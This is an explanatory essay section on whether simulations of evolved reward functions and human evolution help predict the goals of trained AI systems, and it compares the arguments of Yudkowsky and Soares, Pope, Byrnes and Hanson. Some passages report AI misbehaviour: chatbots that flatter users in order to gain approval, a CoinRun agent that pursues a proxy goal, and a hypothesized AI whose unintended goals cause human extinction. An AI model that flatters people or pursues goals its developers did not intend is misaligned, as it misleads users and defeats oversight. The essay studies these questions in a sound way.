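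Evolution might also make learners less dependent on reward of any kind. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) starts from the fact that reward carries little information. A goat that falls ill, for example, learns that something was bad but not what. Suppose a mutation lets some other information affect learning, so that a bitter smell starts to change the goat's behaviour before it falls ill. If the change is usually in the right direction, selection keeps the mutation. As such mutations accumulate, the goats learn faster and rely less on illness. On this hypothesis, animals first discover through reward what is worth learning, and evolution then improves how they learn it. The longer this went on, the less an animal's inherited reward function would help to predict what it will learn to do.

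## Do the simulations show evolution installing values or behaviours?

The simulations show evolution installing both values (goals, in the sense used so far) and behaviours, sometimes in the same population. In Ackley and Littman's long simulation run, selection seems to have protected a liking for food first and the habit of approaching it later. Whether a population ends up with goals or behaviours depends partly on its world and partly on what the programmer let the genes specify.

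The argument for expecting goals in some worlds and behaviours in others runs as follows:

1. A goal can be simpler to encode in genes than the behaviour that achieves it.
2. A goal can stay right when the behaviour that achieves it has to change.
3. An animal born with the right behaviour avoids the cost of learning it.
4. So selection should favour inherited goals where the world changes often, learning is cheap and the behaviour is hard to encode. It should favour innate behaviour where the world is stable, learning is costly and the behaviour is easy to encode.

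Ackley and Littman's simulation provides the best evidence that goals can be simpler than behaviours, since learners that started with random goals outlasted agents that had random behaviour and could not learn. The evidence is mixed on whether goals still work when the world changes. The reward that Sorg and colleagues chose for a world with a dark room also worked well in one with a strong fan, but the liking for pits that evolved in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation would be deadly if food stopped collecting there. Mayley's simulation supports the premise about the drawbacks of learning, since most of its organisms were born with the whole solution only when learning carried a penalty.

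The first premise probably holds only for some goals. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes can't directly make people afraid of death. Genes would have to link fear to the concept of death, but each brain learns that concept for itself, and it probably doesn't form in a predictable place. Turner infers that genes can't hardcode many human values and biases. The simulations avoid this difficulty because the programmers gave every agent a ready-made input for "plant" or "predator", so evolution only has to assign that input a reward value. If agents had to learn to recognize plants from raw images, a goal about plants might be no easier to inherit than the skill of finding them.

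A rough calculation with the goats shows how the conditions in the conclusion trade off against each other. Suppose a new poisonous plant replaces the old one every T generations, and an instinct against the new plant takes 100 generations to spread. A herd that relies on instinct alone loses half its kids in each of those 100 generations and none afterwards, so on average it loses a fraction 50/T of its kids per generation. A herd that relies on disliking illness loses 2 per cent of its kids in every generation, because each kid has to learn. Disliking illness is therefore better if T is below 2,500. If the instinct is harder to encode and takes 1,000 generations to spread, that threshold rises to 25,000.

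But a herd can use both methods. Its kids then learn to avoid each new plant while the instinct is spreading, and the herd never loses more than 2 per cent. The hiding effect would slow the instinct's spread. This combination is the Baldwin effect, and it works better than either method alone as long as the goal is still intact when the next plant arrives. Shielding, the decay of goals that innate behaviour has made unnecessary, could remove that advantage.

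None of the experiments described so far varied stability, cost and ease of encoding together, so different parts of the support for the conclusion come from different simulated worlds. Evolution can also produce complex behaviour without using goals. The Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* describes agents that evolved to gather resources over long distances with no explicit goal or reward signal, when they had rich sensory inputs and large, stable environments. By the argument, such a world should produce innate behaviour, if "stable" means that the same behaviour kept working.

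### Three claims that are easily merged

Saying that evolution gave an animal its values can mean that selection produced the animal's reward signals, that the animal came to pursue what those signals reward, or that what it pursues matches what increases its fitness. The first can be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, in which every standard population evolved a reward for food, are good evidence that selection can choose reward signals.

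A learner won't necessarily pursue what its signals reward. Sorg and colleagues rewarded their forgetful agent only for eating, but it learned to wait in the wrong place.

"Pursue" also has a stronger sense, in which an agent represents a goal internally and chooses actions because they lead to it. A contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, an online discussion, points out that a model trained with a reward function need not have an explicit goal of maximizing it, or even represent it. Ackley and Littman's action network has 56 weights that map what the agent sees to where it moves, and no obvious place to hold a goal. It can acquire habits that its evaluation network rates highly, which is pursuit only in the weaker sense. Sorg and colleagues' agents did plan, but the programmers had built in the planning and specified the reward to maximize. Neither experiment can show whether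 a learner would form a goal of its own.

A reward can also match fitness in two senses, in its content or in its results. Singh and colleagues' reward for opening boxes differs from fitness in content, but it led agents to higher fitness than a reward for fitness alone did. If the boxes were always empty, the same reward would keep agents opening them with no benefit to fitness.

### The argument from human evolution

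Writers on AI safety disagree about whether human evolution helps predict the goals of trained AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think it does. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an AI far more capable than people would end up with goals nobody intended and would cause human extinction as a side effect of pursuing them. An online supplement to the book, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, sets out much of their argument from evolution.

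The argument is that squirrels had to survive the winter long before any squirrel could have understood that food would run short, that it would starve without food, and that a starved squirrel has no young. Selection therefore favoured squirrels with an urge to hide nuts, because it could not produce squirrels that hid them as part of a plan to pass on their genes.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain human taste in the same way. Connecting the taste of sugar to an existing reward system took much less genetic change than building in a concept of nutrition. This worked well enough in the ancestral environment because sweetness correlated with nutrition, which correlated with having children. Then people became clever enough to make food far sweeter than anything their ancestors ate, and the tastiest diet became an unhealthy one.

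Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also tends to keep whatever mechanism most easily improves behaviour, regardless of what the programmers wanted. Two goals often fit the training data equally well. For example, a chatbot that learns from people's ratings may be rewarded equally for helping them and for getting them to say it helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think chatbots that flatter their users have acquired something like the squirrel's urge.

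The strongest version of the argument doesn't require training to work as evolution did. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares list the differences themselves. Everything natural selection passes on has to fit into about three billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts each of a network's billions or trillions of weights directly. They think this makes good values less likely in AIs, because a small genome favours simple solutions, and it was simpler to build a primate that really cares about its friends than one with a complete guide to when it can safely betray them. A large network has room for something much closer to such a guide.

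*Human Values Are Contingent* adds that empathy may have begun as a shortcut. An ape can predict other apes by using its own brain as a model of theirs, and so it winces when another ape is hurt. An AI doesn't start with a brain like ours, so it can't take that shortcut. On this view, human kindness depended on accidents that training won't repeat. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even evolution would repeat them if it started again from jellyfish.

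The squirrel is an awkward example, though, because its urge to hide nuts could be a goal or a behaviour. If a squirrel finds it rewarding to have nuts hidden, it should learn new ways to hide them when the old ones fail. If digging and burying are only inborn movements, it will keep making them even where they do no good. An animal uses all its intelligence to pursue a goal but not to perform an inborn movement, so the danger Yudkowsky and Soares describe requires an AI with goals. Taste is a better example, since people have put a great deal of ingenuity into making sweets.

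### What did evolution act on?

Quintin Pope replies in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that evolution and AI training act on different things. Evolution shaped how human brains learn, including what they find rewarding, and each brain then formed its own values during its lifetime. AI training, by contrast, adjusts the network itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares would describe someone who lives on sweets as trained by evolution in one environment and now misbehaving in another. Pope argues that nobody alive was trained in the ancestral environment. A modern child's brain starts with an old reward system, learns from scratch in a world full of sweets, and comes to like them. Pope considers this a second training run on different data, and argues that it therefore tells us nothing about how a finished AI will behave when it meets something new. Pope considers the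 way individual people learn from experience much more informative.

The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a predicted sudden jump in AI's abilities, like the one humanity made when culture took off. Pope attributes humanity's jump to a peculiarity of evolution. A brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, at two a second, but the results were lost at death until people could pass on knowledge through culture. Pope argues that no sensible developer would run billions of learning steps for each step of an outer loop and then delete what the learner had learned.

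Quintin Pope also claims that once we understand the mechanism behind humanity's jump, and know that it doesn't apply to AI, we should stop citing evolution in forecasts of AI development altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would make us discard most arguments from past cases. The objection is fair as a general warning, and evolution may still hold lessons that don't depend on that one mechanism. But if the explanation of a past event rests on a feature that AI training lacks, the event loses most of its force as a precedent for predicting a similar event in AI.

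Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, had already proposed another comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He compares the genome to the program that engineers write and a human lifetime to the training run, so engineers take the place of natural selection. He expects them to design the learning algorithm themselves rather than find it by automated search, because learning algorithms rest on simple principles but take a lot of computing to run.

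This comparison comes with a theory of the brain. In *Two subsystems*, from an online series he revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which learns from scratch and makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain, and a much smaller Steering Subsystem. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the steering part as mostly hardwired and as the source of the goals and reward signals that shape learning. According to *New version of Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2026), all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from this innate reward function.

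A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guesses that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the inborn reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. If that is roughly right, evolution installed the beginnings of human values, and most of their content comes from experience.

The table shows how the comparisons line up with the simulations of evolved rewards.

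| Case | Outer process | What it sets | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanagawa and Doya's agents | Selection | Weights of the reward function | A newborn network learns from the rewards |
| Human evolution, according to Pope and Byrnes | Natural selection | How the brain learns and what it finds rewarding | A brain learns during one lifetime |
| AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares compare it | Gradient descent | Every weight in the network | The trained network acts |
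| AI, as Byrnes compares it | Engineers | Learning algorithm and reward function | A network learns during training |

The simulated agents have the same arrangement as the human brain, so these simulations are reasonable, though very simple, models of human evolution. They resemble AI training only under Byrnes's comparison, in which a team of people replaces evolution as the outer process.

Someone can reject the analogy without thinking that AI is safe. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes agrees with about 90 per cent of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. His later *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026) warns that an AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning and search would tend to become ruthless. The warning doesn't cover today's large language models, which he thinks still get most of their abilities from imitating text.

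### Replies to the book

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, which the economist Robin Hanson published the day the book came out, reduces the book's argument to the claim that even if you know how selection or training shaped a mind, you can predict little about what it will want outside those conditions. On this view, nobody could have foreseen the peacock's tail or the appeal of the calorie-free sweetener sucralose.

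The simulations only partly support the claim that evolved rewards are unpredictable. Kanagawa and Doya's populations differed in whether they rewarded movement and whether they feared predators, so someone who had seen one population could not have predicted these traits in the next. The reward for food, however, was easy to predict. In these simulations, the unpredictable rewards were mostly those that mattered less for survival or had a substitute. For example, grouping may have substituted for fear of predators.

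*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training a model for a task is more like breeding than natural selection, because somebody chooses what to select for. A breeder can still get more than he selected for. Waddington bred flies that lost a wing cross-vein when exposed to heat, and ended up with flies that lacked the vein even without heat. He saw this change as it began because he checked untreated flies in every generation. How reassuring the breeding analogy is therefore depends on whether developers can see what a network has learned as easily as Waddington could see a missing cross-vein.

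*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution is a poor source of evidence in any case, because it isn't a person and has no goals to be faithful to. It adds that we now have direct evidence of how trained AI systems behave in new situations, and that even low-quality direct evidence is better.

### Where the simulations bear on the dispute

This dispute has been explicitly linked to some of the simulations. Pope cites MAML, which by his figures used 10 to 40 times as much computation in its inner loop as in its outer one, and *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, which got about the same performance with almost no inner loop. He takes this as a sign that developers have little reason to copy evolution's two-level arrangement. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the parts of the supplement described above, use squirrels, beavers and apes to make their argument. Connecting either side to Ackley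 and Littman, to Singh and colleagues or to Kanagawa and Doya is an inference.

The simulations most directly support the claim that an outer process which selects for one thing can produce learners that are rewarded for another. This happened repeatedly, and it doesn't depend on genes. Singh and colleagues found their rewards by trying thousands of candidates in turn, and the best ones still rewarded things other than eating. Engineers who adjust a reward function until the results look right are doing a small version of the same search, and Byrnes expects them to proceed by trial and error. The reward that works best may not describe what they want. Charlie Steiner comments in the same online discussion that future AI systems might do a lot of meta-learning, in which case evolution could be a better guide to them than human learning is.

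How far the rewards depart from fitness depends on each simulation's design. Kanagawa and Doya's agents could evolve a liking for pits because the programmers included a weight for seeing one. Shielding was possible in Ackley and Littman's world because children inherited both goals and behaviour. Sorg and colleagues' reward for neglected actions was useless to agents that could plan far enough ahead. With different inputs or a better planner, the same selection process would have produced different goals.

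The simulations provide very little evidence about two steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. The first is that gradient descent gives a network goals of its own, as opposed to habits. The second is that goals which served their purpose in training stop serving it once the learner is clever enough to change its world. Humans did this when they invented artificial sweeteners, which satisfy a taste for sugar without the calories, but no simulated forager did anything similar.

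Trained networks provide some evidence on whether learned aims persist when the environment changes. *IABIED Book Review* describes a 2022 experiment with the video game CoinRun, in which researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely got the coin. The programmers had chosen the reward themselves and no outer loop had altered it, so the failure arose within training, and Pope's distinction between evolution and training does not rule it out. The review gives the usual explanation, that "go to the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward as long as the coin never moved, and mentions more varied training as one remedy. More variety also helped Chalmers's evolved learning rules, which had the same weakness.
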